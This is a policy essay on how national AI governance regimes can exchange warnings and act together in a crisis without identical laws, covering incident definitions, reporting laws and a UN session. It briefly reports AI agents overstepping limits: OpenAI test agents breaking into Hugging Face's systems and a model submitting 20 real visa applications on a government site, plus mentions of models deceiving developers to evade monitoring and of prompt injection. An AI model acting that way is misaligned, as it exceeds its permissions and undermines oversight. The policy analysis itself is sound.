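# How national AI governance systems can work together in a crisis without identical laws

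## What does it mean for national AI rules to work together in a crisis?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) under different laws and through different agencies, but AI systems operate across borders. A company may train a model in one country, run it on computers in another and sell access to hospitals, banks and software firms in dozens more. If the model fails or someone misuses it, several governments may have to recognise the event, warn one another and act within hours. Interoperability means that national governance systems can exchange information and act together while their laws stay different. Harmonisation means making the laws the same, or nearly so. The practical question is how much harmonisation a joint response to an AI crisis needs, and how much governments could achieve with only compatible definitions, thresholds, report formats and contact points.

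### The Baltimore hydrants

Fire departments ran into a similar problem in 1904. On 7 February a fire started in Baltimore, and within a few hours engine companies arrived by train from Washington, but their hoses had different threads from the Baltimore hydrants and would not fit. More companies came from New York, Philadelphia, Harrisburg and elsewhere, and some of their hoses fitted while others did not, according to *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants* (Seck and Evans, 2004), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The local and visiting crews, with 1,231 firefighters and 57 engines in total, took thirty hours to put out the fire, which destroyed 1,526 buildings over seventy city blocks.

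According to NIST's *History*, the visiting trucks could not connect at all, but the mixed account is probably right. Seck and Evans call the threads a commonly cited factor in the destruction and do not estimate how many buildings matching hoses would have saved.

The couplings didn't match because manufacturers had patented their own hydrant designs, including the threads, which protected them from competition. An employee of NIST's predecessor found about 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling across the country. Insurers and the National Fire Protection Association had argued for a common thread before the fire but won little support. In 1905 a committee of the association set the standard at 2.5 inches across with 7.5 threads per inch for hose outlets, and 4.5 inches with 4 threads per inch for the larger outlets that feed fire engines. Cities needed the same couplings, but each could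 keep its own fire code, building rules, chain of command and way of paying firefighters.

Even a fire-hose coupling standard made up of only four numbers spread slowly. By 1914, only 287 of some 8,000 cities and towns had conforming equipment. By 1917, 897 cities had agreed to adopt the standard and 390 were using it. Some switched only after a large fire of their own. In Oakland, California, engines with standard 2.5-inch couplings arrived to find 3-inch hydrants during a 1991 fire that killed 25 people, and the city later replaced its hydrants. When Seck and Evans checked the 48 most populous US cities in 2004, they found fully standard hydrants in 18, although about 40 had at least the standard hose outlet. Neighbouring districts with different hydrants still help one another because their engines carry adaptors, and crews near the line between Maryland and Washington do so routinely.

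For AI governance, the adaptor may be a better precedent than the standard, because neither city has to vote on it and they only have to know what the other has installed. The gap between 897 and 390 is a reason not to count signatures as working connections. The comparison with AI fails in one respect, because a thread that does not fit is obvious at once, whereas two governments can exchange a report, read it differently and notice only after they have acted on it.

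### Interoperability and its neighbours

Interoperability began as a technical term for the ability of machines and software to exchange data. Governments now also apply the term to policy, including at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but there is no global agreement on what it means in that context, according to Tech Policy Press' *Interoperability in AI Governance*. Researchers use it when they compare ethics, regulation and standards. For example, *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison through country studies of China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. *AI Governance, Interoperability, and Good practices* (2024), a draft by the Policy Network on AI at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, uses the term to cover all the ways different AI governance initiatives could work together.

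The European Commission's *Introduction to the European Interoperability Framework* defines interoperability as the ability of organisations to "interact towards mutually beneficial goals" by sharing information and knowledge through their working processes and the data their computer systems exchange. This definition does not require the organisations to be alike.

*Policy Alignment* (2024), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, distinguishes two kinds of interoperability that are often conflated. Policy interoperability is how similar the provisions of two frameworks are, commonly measured by whether complying with one makes it easier to comply with the other. Institutional interoperability is how well the functions of two institutions line up, so that they can cooperate or recognise each other's work. A company with customers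 in thirty markets cares mostly about policy interoperability, but an official who receives a warning in a crisis needs to know whether the sender is a body like her own and whether it can do what she is about to ask.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) treats harmonisation and interoperability as effectively one concept, since both simplify the governance landscape. Treating them as one does little harm when the concerns are trade, barriers to new firms and companies that shop around for the mildest regulator, as they are in that paper. In a crisis, it hides the choice that governments face, because a legislature may need years to align a statute, while two agencies can exchange telephone numbers this week. Work on trade and compliance can also leave room for different laws. Tech Policy Press' *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* recommends approaches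 that give coherence "without requiring identical rules across jurisdictions".

Trade policy has two further terms, mutual recognition and equivalence, that are easy to confuse with interoperability. *Trade-Related International Regulatory Co-operation* (2016), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of mostly high-income states, discusses both alongside harmonisation. Under mutual recognition, the importing country accepts a test or certificate from the exporting country and does not assess the product again. Under equivalence, the importing country accepts that the exporting country's different requirements achieve the same objective as its own, and both sets of rules stay in force.

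Suppose two states both want a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to be tested before release. Harmonisation would mean writing the same test into both laws. Mutual recognition would mean that each state accepts certificates from the other's evaluators. Equivalence would mean that each accepts the other's testing law, even if the tests differ. The OECD expects equivalence agreements to succeed mostly in well-defined areas, such as organic food, and between countries whose regulatory approaches are already similar. Frontier AI is a poor candidate for such agreements because the area is not well defined and the most important states often have dissimilar regulatory approaches.

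The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation* reported in 2013 that states were moving away from full harmonisation towards more flexible options such as mutual recognition agreements. The OECD's *The Contribution of Mutual Recognition to International Regulatory Co-operation* counts mutual recognition as one of eleven mechanisms. But harmonisation, mutual recognition and equivalence, as trade officials use the terms, mostly settle whether a product may enter a market. None of them provides a way for one government to warn another. Equivalence could make a warning system more necessary. If state B excuses state A's companies from filing incident reports in B because A's reporting law is good enough, B loses its own source of information and depends on A to pass the reports on. Conversely, two governments that accept none of each other's approvals can still agree on a form and a telephone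 number for warnings.

### Four layers

The European Commission's *Interoperability layers* divides interoperability into four layers: legal, organisational, semantic and technical. The framework concerns digital public services and gives no AI cases, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, starts to corrupt cargo records in ports. Its developer is in state A, and several of the ports are in state B.

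Legal interoperability means that organisations under different legal frameworks, policies and strategies can work together. In the port case, a confidentiality law forbids A's regulator from sharing the developer's report with foreign authorities. That law would block the warning even if A and B had identical AI statutes. The Commission's remedy begins with an "interoperability check", in which officials screen existing law for such barriers. An exception for urgent warnings might be enough, leaving the rest of both legal systems unchanged.

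At the organisational layer, administrations align their processes, responsibilities and expectations. A's digital regulator handles AI failures and sends its message to B's digital regulator because the two have similar names. But in B, the cyber-security agency handles AI failures and the transport ministry is responsible for ports, so the message sits in the wrong inbox until Monday. To avoid this, A and B have to document who does what and agree on the route beforehand, for instance in a memorandum of understanding. They do not have to reorganise their ministries.

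The Commission's text describes semantic interoperability as "what is sent is what is understood", which covers both meaning and format. Suppose A reports that the agent is "contained", meaning that the developer has stopped selling new licences. B's officials think the agent has stopped running, so they reopen the ports. Differences in format can also mislead. If A writes an incident date as 04/05 to mean the fifth of April, B may read it as the fourth of May.

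The technical layer consists of the applications and infrastructure that link the systems, including secure communication protocols. It fails when, for example, A sends B an encrypted file of the agent's activity logs and B's software cannot open it. This is probably the easiest of the four failures to find in advance, since a single test message would expose it.

The Commission also says that agreements on these layers should be detailed enough to achieve their aim while leaving each organisation "the maximum feasible internal and national autonomy". The 1905 thread followed the same principle. The framework offers limited evidence about crises, though, because it developed among states that share a legislature and a court, and it deals with routine exchanges. Under the European Union's *Interoperable Europe Act* (2024), which gives such cooperation a legal basis, member states keep their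 competence over public security, defence and national security, and need not supply information whose disclosure would harm their essential interests in those fields. A severe AI incident could easily fall within them. The layers are therefore best used as a checklist of where a connection can fail, and they do not show that governments will share sensitive facts under pressure. The checklist may change, since the European Commission's *Highlights from the fourth Interoperable Europe Board meeting* (2026) listed the framework's revision as still in progress in May.

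### Incident, hazard, emergency, crisis

Officials who want to warn each other first need a shared name for the event. The OECD proposed definitions after more than 18 months of deliberation among experts and policymakers, and *Name it to tame it*, its introduction to them, sets them out. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

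- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event in which the development or use of an AI system is potentially harmful. For example, if an agent breaks out of its test environment and engineers stop it before it does any damage, that is a hazard, or in everyday language a near miss. The OECD uses other terms for more serious events, including "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster".

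The OECD's definition of an incident is broad enough to include both a breach of copyright law and a blackout, so a duty officer cannot tell from the word alone whether to alert a minister. The OECD wanted regulators in different jurisdictions to have the same reference points, but left each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address. This can work only if each government tells the others what it has decided. If country A collects reports of hazards and country B collects only reports of incidents, a lack of reports from B does not rule out a near miss there. The legal definitions now in force differ in this way.

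The OECD's terms classify events by harm, while "emergency" and "crisis" describe the response an event requires. An emergency requires immediate action to prevent or limit serious harm. A crisis is an incident too fast, widespread or severe for routine national handling to contain.

Suppose an AI system for ambulance dispatch sends a crew to the wrong address and a patient is harmed. This is an incident, and the investigation can take weeks. If the errors continue, the city has an emergency and must return to manual dispatch immediately. If the errors come from a faulty update that has also reached dispatch centres in nine countries, and no national authority can withdraw it or determine how far it has spread, the incident has become a crisis.

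The order is not fixed, since a hazard can be an emergency before it has hurt anyone if only hours remain to act. States may also disagree about what counts as a crisis, because a failure that a large state's agencies contain routinely may overwhelm a small state's. A government therefore learns little from a foreign message that uses the word "crisis" without observable facts, such as how fast the failure is spreading, how many countries it has reached, and whether anyone can stop it.

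The cause of a crisis may be one of the last things governments learn about it. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks in many countries on the same day. AI had no known part in it, but an AI failure could look much the same in its first hours. Governments would then have to start talking to each other before anyone knew whether it was an AI incident.

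### What has to fit

Between the government that discovers a crisis and the governments that it must warn, five things have to fit.

- What counts. Governments need not cover the same events, but each has to know which events the others recognise. Hazards and near misses are the likeliest gap.
- When a government raises it. The escalation threshold is the condition under which a government takes an incident that it has been handling at home to other governments. If A waits for confirmed harm while B expects to hear of a credible suspicion, B will take A's silence for good news.
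- What the report says. A shared minimum report, the smallest set of facts that every participating government agrees to send in the same form, would do the work of the standard thread. Each state could keep its own longer form for domestic use.
- Who receives it. Each state needs a contact point, a named office that sends and receives warnings at any hour. How the warning travels onward inside the state is a domestic matter, provided that it does travel.
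- Who may act. In the port case B can disconnect the agent from its own ports, but it probably cannot order a developer in A to shut the agent down everywhere. It has to ask an authority in A that can, so it needs to know beforehand which authority that is, and whether A's law allows it to act on a foreign government's request.

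## Why agree on procedures rather than on identical laws?

Governments could try to make these five things fit by passing the same AI law everywhere, or they could keep their own laws and agree only on how to warn one another and act together. The argument for agreeing on procedures has three premises:

1. AI incidents can spread faster than governments can negotiate a treaty or align their statutes.
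2. States differ in legal tradition, capacity and aims, so identical laws are a distant prospect.
3. To contain an incident, governments need a few shared facts, such as which system has failed, where it is running and who can stop it. They do not need a shared rulebook.

Governments should therefore start by agreeing on procedures now, without waiting for their laws to match. It does not follow that compatible procedures would make common safety rules unnecessary, and that claim is much harder to defend.

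### How good are the premises?

An attack can happen faster than a negotiation. In September 2026 Calif, a cyber-security company in Palo Alto, California, showed how its researchers had used AI tools to build an attack on WeChat, the messaging and payment app that much of daily life in China depends on. The attack took full control of an account in seconds, Thorbecke reported in *AI armageddon looks different from China*. The UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every member state, in September 2025. It held the main session in July 2026 and will hold the next in May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The Dialogue moves at this pace even though it does not write binding rules.

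Governments can't draft a report form or a law in the middle of a crisis, so speed favours procedures only if governments can agree on them sooner than on laws. They probably can, since a ministry can usually name a contact point without a vote in parliament. But a narrow treaty on how to exchange messages can also come early. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes how twenty nations agreed on common telegraph standards in 1865, before incompatible systems had become entrenched. The argument about speed therefore applies to broad treaties.

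An adviser at the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry told the Dialogue on 7 July 2026 that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk" AI, according to *Thematic discussion 3*, the United Nations' transcript of the session. The European Union classifies systems largely by their use, the United States relies on sectoral and voluntary rules, and other countries require companies to register algorithms or label content. The same model can therefore be high-risk in one country and lightly regulated in another.

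A government's capacity to oversee AI doesn't follow the size of its country's AI industry. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary on the incident channel that the US and China agreed to set up in September 2026, Lee and Hedlin report that US developers released 59 notable AI models in 2025 and British developers released one. Yet they put the annual budget of the main US federal testing centre at $15 million and that of its British counterpart at almost $90 million. Many poorer states have no comparable body, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to one of the July session's co-chairs.

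Aims differ as well. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. So a global law built around the safety of frontier models would not be the first choice of many governments that would have to pass it. Rich and powerful states also disagree about the dangers. After a week in which Silicon Valley executives talked about AI destroying humanity, China's minister of state security published an essay on his own fears. He ranked the loss of social stability through deepfakes and influence operations first and cyber threats second, and he did not mention extinction, as Thorbecke notes.

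The argument depends most on the premise about shared facts, which the WeChat case partly supports. Calif told WeChat's owner, Tencent, what it had found, and Tencent's engineers fixed the flaws quickly. The two companies needed a description of the flaws and someone at Tencent who would read it, not a common AI law. But this was an easy case, because a single company could make the repair and was willing to, nobody appears to have been using the attack, and neither government had to issue an order. If the company that can stop a system refuses, sharing the facts will not be enough, and some government will need the legal power to compel it.

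Castro (2025), in *China US can compete and cooperate on AI*, likewise argues that China and the US, the two leading AI powers, can report incidents to each other, do joint research and test systems together without shared laws or aligned regulations. He compares this to US-Soviet work on nuclear safety during the Cold War.

### The July session in Geneva

The second morning of the Dialogue's Geneva meeting covered safe and trustworthy AI and the "interoperability and compatibility of approaches". The opening facilitator compared AI governance to electricity. Countries have different plugs and voltages, but travellers' laptops still work because engineers have developed adaptors and common standards. The facilitator said that "harmonization is neither realistic nor entirely necessary", but that interoperability is essential.

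The United Nations transcript is an unofficial record produced by speech-recognition software, and it garbles several names. It labels the facilitator as a speaker for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), although the chair had just announced two other UN bodies. The label is probably right, because the facilitator then described what WIPO has done "for decades" to help different national laws work together.

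The comparison with plugs makes the problem look slightly easier than it is. A travel adaptor changes the shape of the pins but not the voltage, so an American hairdryer will fit a European socket and then burn out. Laptops work in both places because their chargers accept both voltages. Likewise, two governments can agree on the format of a report and still misunderstand each other because they define "contained" differently. The facilitator's phrase "nor entirely necessary" allows for this, since it implies that some harmonisation is necessary.

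Costa Rica, which co-chaired the session, offered the most concrete proposal, under the name "minimal viable interoperability". Before the 2027 Dialogue, it wants countries to make progress on:

- shared terminology;
- comparable risk classifications;
- consistent documentation;
- interoperable incident reporting;
- methods for evaluating AI systems in many languages.

It also calls on them to build pathways towards mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates. This is a good agenda for ordinary governance, but a crisis response needs less. A duty officer can send a warning without mutual recognition of certificates or a common method for evaluating a model in Quechua. Latvia made a narrower request, for minimum compatibility on incident reporting and on the origin of training data. It did so after developers of a European language model had to filter out millions of articles from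 a disinformation network and found no channel for warning others.

Most governments that addressed the point agreed with the facilitator. Brazil said that interoperability "must not be confused with regulatory uniformity", Ethiopia did not want countries to have to adopt identical models, and Pakistan wanted to connect systems without binding many countries to the rules of a few. But Bangladesh called for binding legal obligations and continued dialogue to harmonise approaches, and a Mexican academic asked for binding minimum standards in all countries.

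The session is decent evidence of what governments are willing to say in public, but weak evidence of what they will do. In their summary, the co-chairs of the whole Dialogue listed the need for cooperation on "inclusive and interoperable approaches" among four areas of emerging convergence, according to UN ODET's digest, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that governments do not negotiate that summary, which reduces its political weight.

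### What "transparency" means, and the arithmetic of translation

Syed Quiser Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology-services company, gave the session's best account of how translation between regimes goes wrong. Hindustan Times' *Innovation exists everywhere, opportunity does not* identifies him as head of the company's Responsible AI Office. Infosys has to comply with AI rules in many countries, so it tried to build an AI model that would map those rules onto one another. Ahmed called the attempt a failure.

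Ahmed's example was transparency, which the EU AI Act and the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) both require, with largely the same intent. But under ISO, he said, a company must be able to explain its model, while under the Act it must supply sufficient evidence, including system logs. An AI model will readily produce a table that puts the two requirements side by side, and an engineer who relied on that table could build an explainable system that keeps no logs. Ahmed concluded that the mapping has to go two or three steps down, to the individual controls that each text requires.

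His summary of the law was loose, because the Act deals with logs mainly in an article on record-keeping, next to the one on transparency. He also did not say which ISO standard he was comparing. The one he named earlier, transcribed as "ISO 22982", may be a mishearing of ISO/IEC 22989, which covers AI terminology. If anything, the Act's separate article on record-keeping helps his case, because it shows that a single word in one text can correspond to parts of several articles in another.

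Such work is slow, so it matters how many mappings governments need. If ten regimes each map their rules directly onto those of every other, they need 45 mappings, one for each pair. For *n* regimes the number is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. If each regime instead maps its rules to one shared report, ten regimes need ten mappings.

| Regimes | Mapping every pair | Mapping each to a shared report |
|---|---|---|
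| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 11 | 55 | 11 |
| 193 (all UN members) | 18,528 | 193 |

With three regimes, the shared report saves no mappings. With ten it saves 35, and an eleventh country needs one new mapping instead of ten. When one of ten countries amends its law, officials revise one mapping instead of the nine that the pairwise method would require. If reading a foreign report takes a separate mapping from writing one, both columns double and their ratio stays the same.

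Governments have begun by comparing frameworks in pairs. Japan told the session that it is working with Singapore and other Southeast Asian colleagues to compare the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that came out of the G7, with the framework of the regional association ASEAN. They found some gaps and many more commonalities, and Japan suggested comparing other pairs. This method is useful for two frameworks that are already close, and it keeps detail that a shared form would lose, but connecting the whole world this way would take a lot of work.

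Software developers faced a similar problem. A technology executive on the second panel recalled that companies once needed a custom integration for each tool they wanted to connect to an AI system. The Model Context Protocol, an open specification for such connections, replaced these custom integrations and became the industry standard in about 18 months. He admitted that the protocol's designers had not built in the right way to check whether an AI system is authorised to act, and had to add this later at some cost. A badly worded question in a shared report would likewise mislead every country that used it.

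The shared report has to be short and easy to revise, because detailed specifications can become outdated. The EU's INSPIRE Directive of 2007 was meant to make environmental data interoperable across member states, but its drafters had fixed datasets in mind. Its detailed specifications clashed with later sensors that report in real time, so the Netherlands had to build costly software to connect the two, as Faveri and colleagues recount.

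Infosys had to compare whole bodies of law because a company must comply with every part of a law. Governments in a crisis have an easier task, because they can state in a shared report whether the system is still running and who can stop it without first agreeing on what "transparency" means. Chin and colleagues warn that even common terms such as "privacy" and "security" mean different things in different legal and cultural settings, which is another reason to leave such terms out of the report.

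### If no law makes companies report

Lee and Hedlin object that even a perfect reporting form for the US-China channel is no use to a government that has no information to put in it. No US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, includes a commitment to find and fix safety problems but no duty to notify a regulator and no deadline. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports of breaches, hacks and other incidents, but it is not a regulator, and its recommendations would need to be backed by enforceable measures.

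China's government, by contrast, has broad authority over technology companies but divides their oversight among the cyberspace administration, the industry ministry, the national planning commission and others. In the version of their commentary published in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lee and Hedlin add that many of the best technical experts work at private research institutes, which cannot make companies open their most advanced models or their internal logs. An American official might therefore have a channel but no information, while a Chinese official might have the authority to get the information but not know which colleague has it or can interpret it.

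A defender of procedures can reply that governments have other ways to learn of an incident. Companies sometimes volunteer reports, and outside researchers find flaws, as Calif did. People who suffer harm can also report it, although Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, told the Geneva session that reporting systems still tend to leave them out. These sources would reveal many incidents, but victims can only report harm that has reached them, and companies have the least reason to volunteer incidents that nobody outside has noticed. If an AI agent escaped its test environment and did no damage, the incident would probably stay secret, even though other governments would badly want to know about it.

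The objection therefore shows that governments should not connect their offices first and leave companies' duties for later, but it does not show that their laws must be identical. One country could require a report within a day and fine companies that miss the deadline, while another could make reporting a condition of a licence. The laws only have to give each government the facts it needs for the shared report. If only one of two countries has such a law, warnings will go mostly from that country to the other, and its government may reasonably ask what it gets in return.

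### Weak rules and lax jurisdictions

A government with hardly any AI rules can call itself compatible with every other government because its laws don't conflict with theirs. Costa Rica's co-chair warned against this when she said that respect for national context "must not become an excuse" for systems that cannot communicate or compare evidence.

If 193 governments had to negotiate identical AI laws, the result might be weaker than what several of them already have. The UAE's adviser warned that a single standard could end up as the lowest common denominator. The Center on International Cooperation sees the same difficulty in any universal forum, where including every country makes the process legitimate but also makes agreement harder.

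A better safeguard is to judge compatibility by performance. If a state receives a test message and can't say which AI systems run its ports and who could switch them off, it isn't compatible, even if its ministers signed an agreement. Some states would fail because they lack staff and money. According to eTrade for all, developing countries need help with incident reporting, so the remedy for them is support. The objection does limit the claim, because compatible procedures are not evidence that the rules behind them are good. Governments should not accept another state's safety approvals just because its contact point works.

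Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, told the session that fragmented rules also let developers and vendors move their activities to places with weaker oversight. Compatible procedures do not prevent this. Identical laws would, but only if almost every state passed and enforced them, because a company that wants to leave needs only one state with weaker oversight.

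Even without an agreement, states can partly prevent developers from avoiding rules by moving abroad. They can attach duties to the sale of a system in their market, as the EU AI Act does, so that a developer who moves must still report if it wants European customers. This works poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lee and Hedlin note in Delo that once developers have published such a model, they see much less of how people use, modify and misuse it.

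Frontier model developers are probably less likely to relocate than Gill's warning suggests. US institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese institutions 35, compared with 13 in the rest of the world, according to Costa Rica's co-chair. The US also holds roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15 per cent. Companies cannot quickly move data centres on that scale, so for now what these two states require at home matters more. Smaller developers and vendors can move easily, so Gill's objection does limit what procedures can achieve in their case.

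### When a warning comes too late

Warnings help only while the danger can still be contained. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI by a large group of experts, told the Geneva session that AI systems may lower the barriers to attacks with biological weapons. If a developer released the weights of a model that helped with such attacks, other governments could learn of it within the hour but could not recall the copies, so the decision that matters for this kind of risk comes before release.

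Several speakers wanted common rules for this reason. One co-chair recalled that the day before, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. A researcher on the UN's scientific panel proposed that countries agree on principles of risk management. One principle might be that nobody may deploy a system whose risk exceeds a threshold set by the government. The director general of the EU's data protection authority gave the example of civil aviation, which he said is safe because the same rules apply whether a passenger boards in Kabul or New York.

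This objection shows that compatible procedures cannot replace common safety rules. Procedures for responding to a crisis cannot prevent it, so governments need common rules where the harm would be irreversible.

States may not need to harmonise much. A baseline could consist of a few requirements for the handful of companies that build frontier models, and each state could enact it through its own statutes and agencies. Aviation rules are largely common across countries, but they are less uniform than the EU official suggested. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state that does not follow an international standard must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization of the difference, and these exceptions are published so that other states know about them.

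AI governance has no equally tested set of rules to start from. A member of the UN's scientific panel told the session that the panel had documented 40 governance models and sets of ethical guidelines, which were rarely tested, and then only by the companies that develop the systems. Governments writing a full baseline today would have to guess at much of it. Reports of incidents and near misses would reduce the guesswork, which is a good reason to start exchanging those reports before the baseline is ready.

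## Would the same incident be reportable in every jurisdiction?

Governments can only warn each other about AI incidents they know of, and the incidents that companies must report differ by jurisdiction. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Three months later, US federal agencies published guidance with a definition of an incident that covers the breach, but reporting under that guidance is voluntary.

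### Laws that wait for harm

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
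- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. The Commission has said in guidance that these include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*), so they have promised to report some events that the Act's own definition may not cover.

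California's law, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
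- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Only the law's deception clause can apply before any harm has occurred, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

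New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, they set a different deadline from California's but use essentially the same definition. Because the definitions are so similar, all three states will probably miss the same events.

China's binding Interim Measures of 2023 cover generative AI services offered to the public. Providers whose models could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register them and pass a security assessment before release, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it and report it to the authorities. A Chinese company may therefore have to report a chatbot's answer that European or American developers would not think to report.

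Chinese guidelines on emergency response, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, come closer to covering the incidents that worry other governments. They sort security incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. But they are only guidance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's measures as a whole mainly target harmful content and security problems and focus less on catastrophic risks.

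### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

The US federal guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), comes from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use that term for AI (source: ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

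The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The definition applies whether the event happens in development, evaluation or ordinary use, and whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

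A cybersecurity incident is one that targets an information system, while a control incident is one that the AI system itself causes. The theft of a model's weights is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the model has done nothing. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without any breach of security. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without being told to causes both.

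*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a real case that fits only one definition. Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

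A cyber-security agency would ask which system the attacker compromised. The visa case involved no attacker and no compromised system, so an existing channel for cyber incidents could discard such a report as a false alarm. NIST seems to have recognised this problem. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering separate parts of its updated response guidance for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

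The word "uninstructed" excludes some events that other governments would want to know about. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. The guidance treats the agent's resulting actions as instructed, so they do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The co-founder of a security company objects to the exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, while Hoefer defends it, arguing that the hijacking of an agent is very different from an agent crossing a boundary unprompted.

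Hoefer is right if the purpose is to learn why models misbehave, but the exclusion is awkward if the purpose is to warn. A hospital whose records an agent is corrupting needs help just as urgently whether or not an attacker is behind it, and investigators may need weeks to find out. The guidance also leaves a severity scoring system to future work, so companies have to decide for themselves which actions are "significant".

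According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a company that follows the guidance first makes any report the law requires, including cybersecurity reports to CISA. It then volunteers information on control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. The article predicts that these practices will become a benchmark for reasonable care, so they may gain some force through contracts and lawsuits. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has gone further, saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but no federal statute backs this requirement.

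| Rule | Does it require actual harm? | Does it count near misses? | Does it cover training and internal testing? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 55 | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, except under the deception clause | Only under the deception clause | Partly: it doesn't exclude unreleased models, but the harm requirement still applies | Yes |
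| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially as in California | Essentially as in California | Essentially as in California | From 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially as in California | Essentially as in California | Essentially as in California | From 2027 |
| US federal guidance | No | Yes | Yes, this is its main subject | No |
| China, Interim Measures | No, illegal content is enough | No | No, only services offered to the public | Yes |
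| China, emergency response guidelines | They grade incidents by severity | They call for early warning | They are aimed at providers of AI services | No |

The US and EU rules largely match for the worst events. If a developer lost control of a frontier model already on the market and people died, it would have to report this in California and the EU, and the event would probably also count as a control incident under the US federal guidance. The rules differ for events that have not yet hurt anyone, when a warning to other governments would be most useful. Only the federal guidance, which is voluntary, clearly covers these events.

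### The Hugging Face breach in California

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July 2026. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

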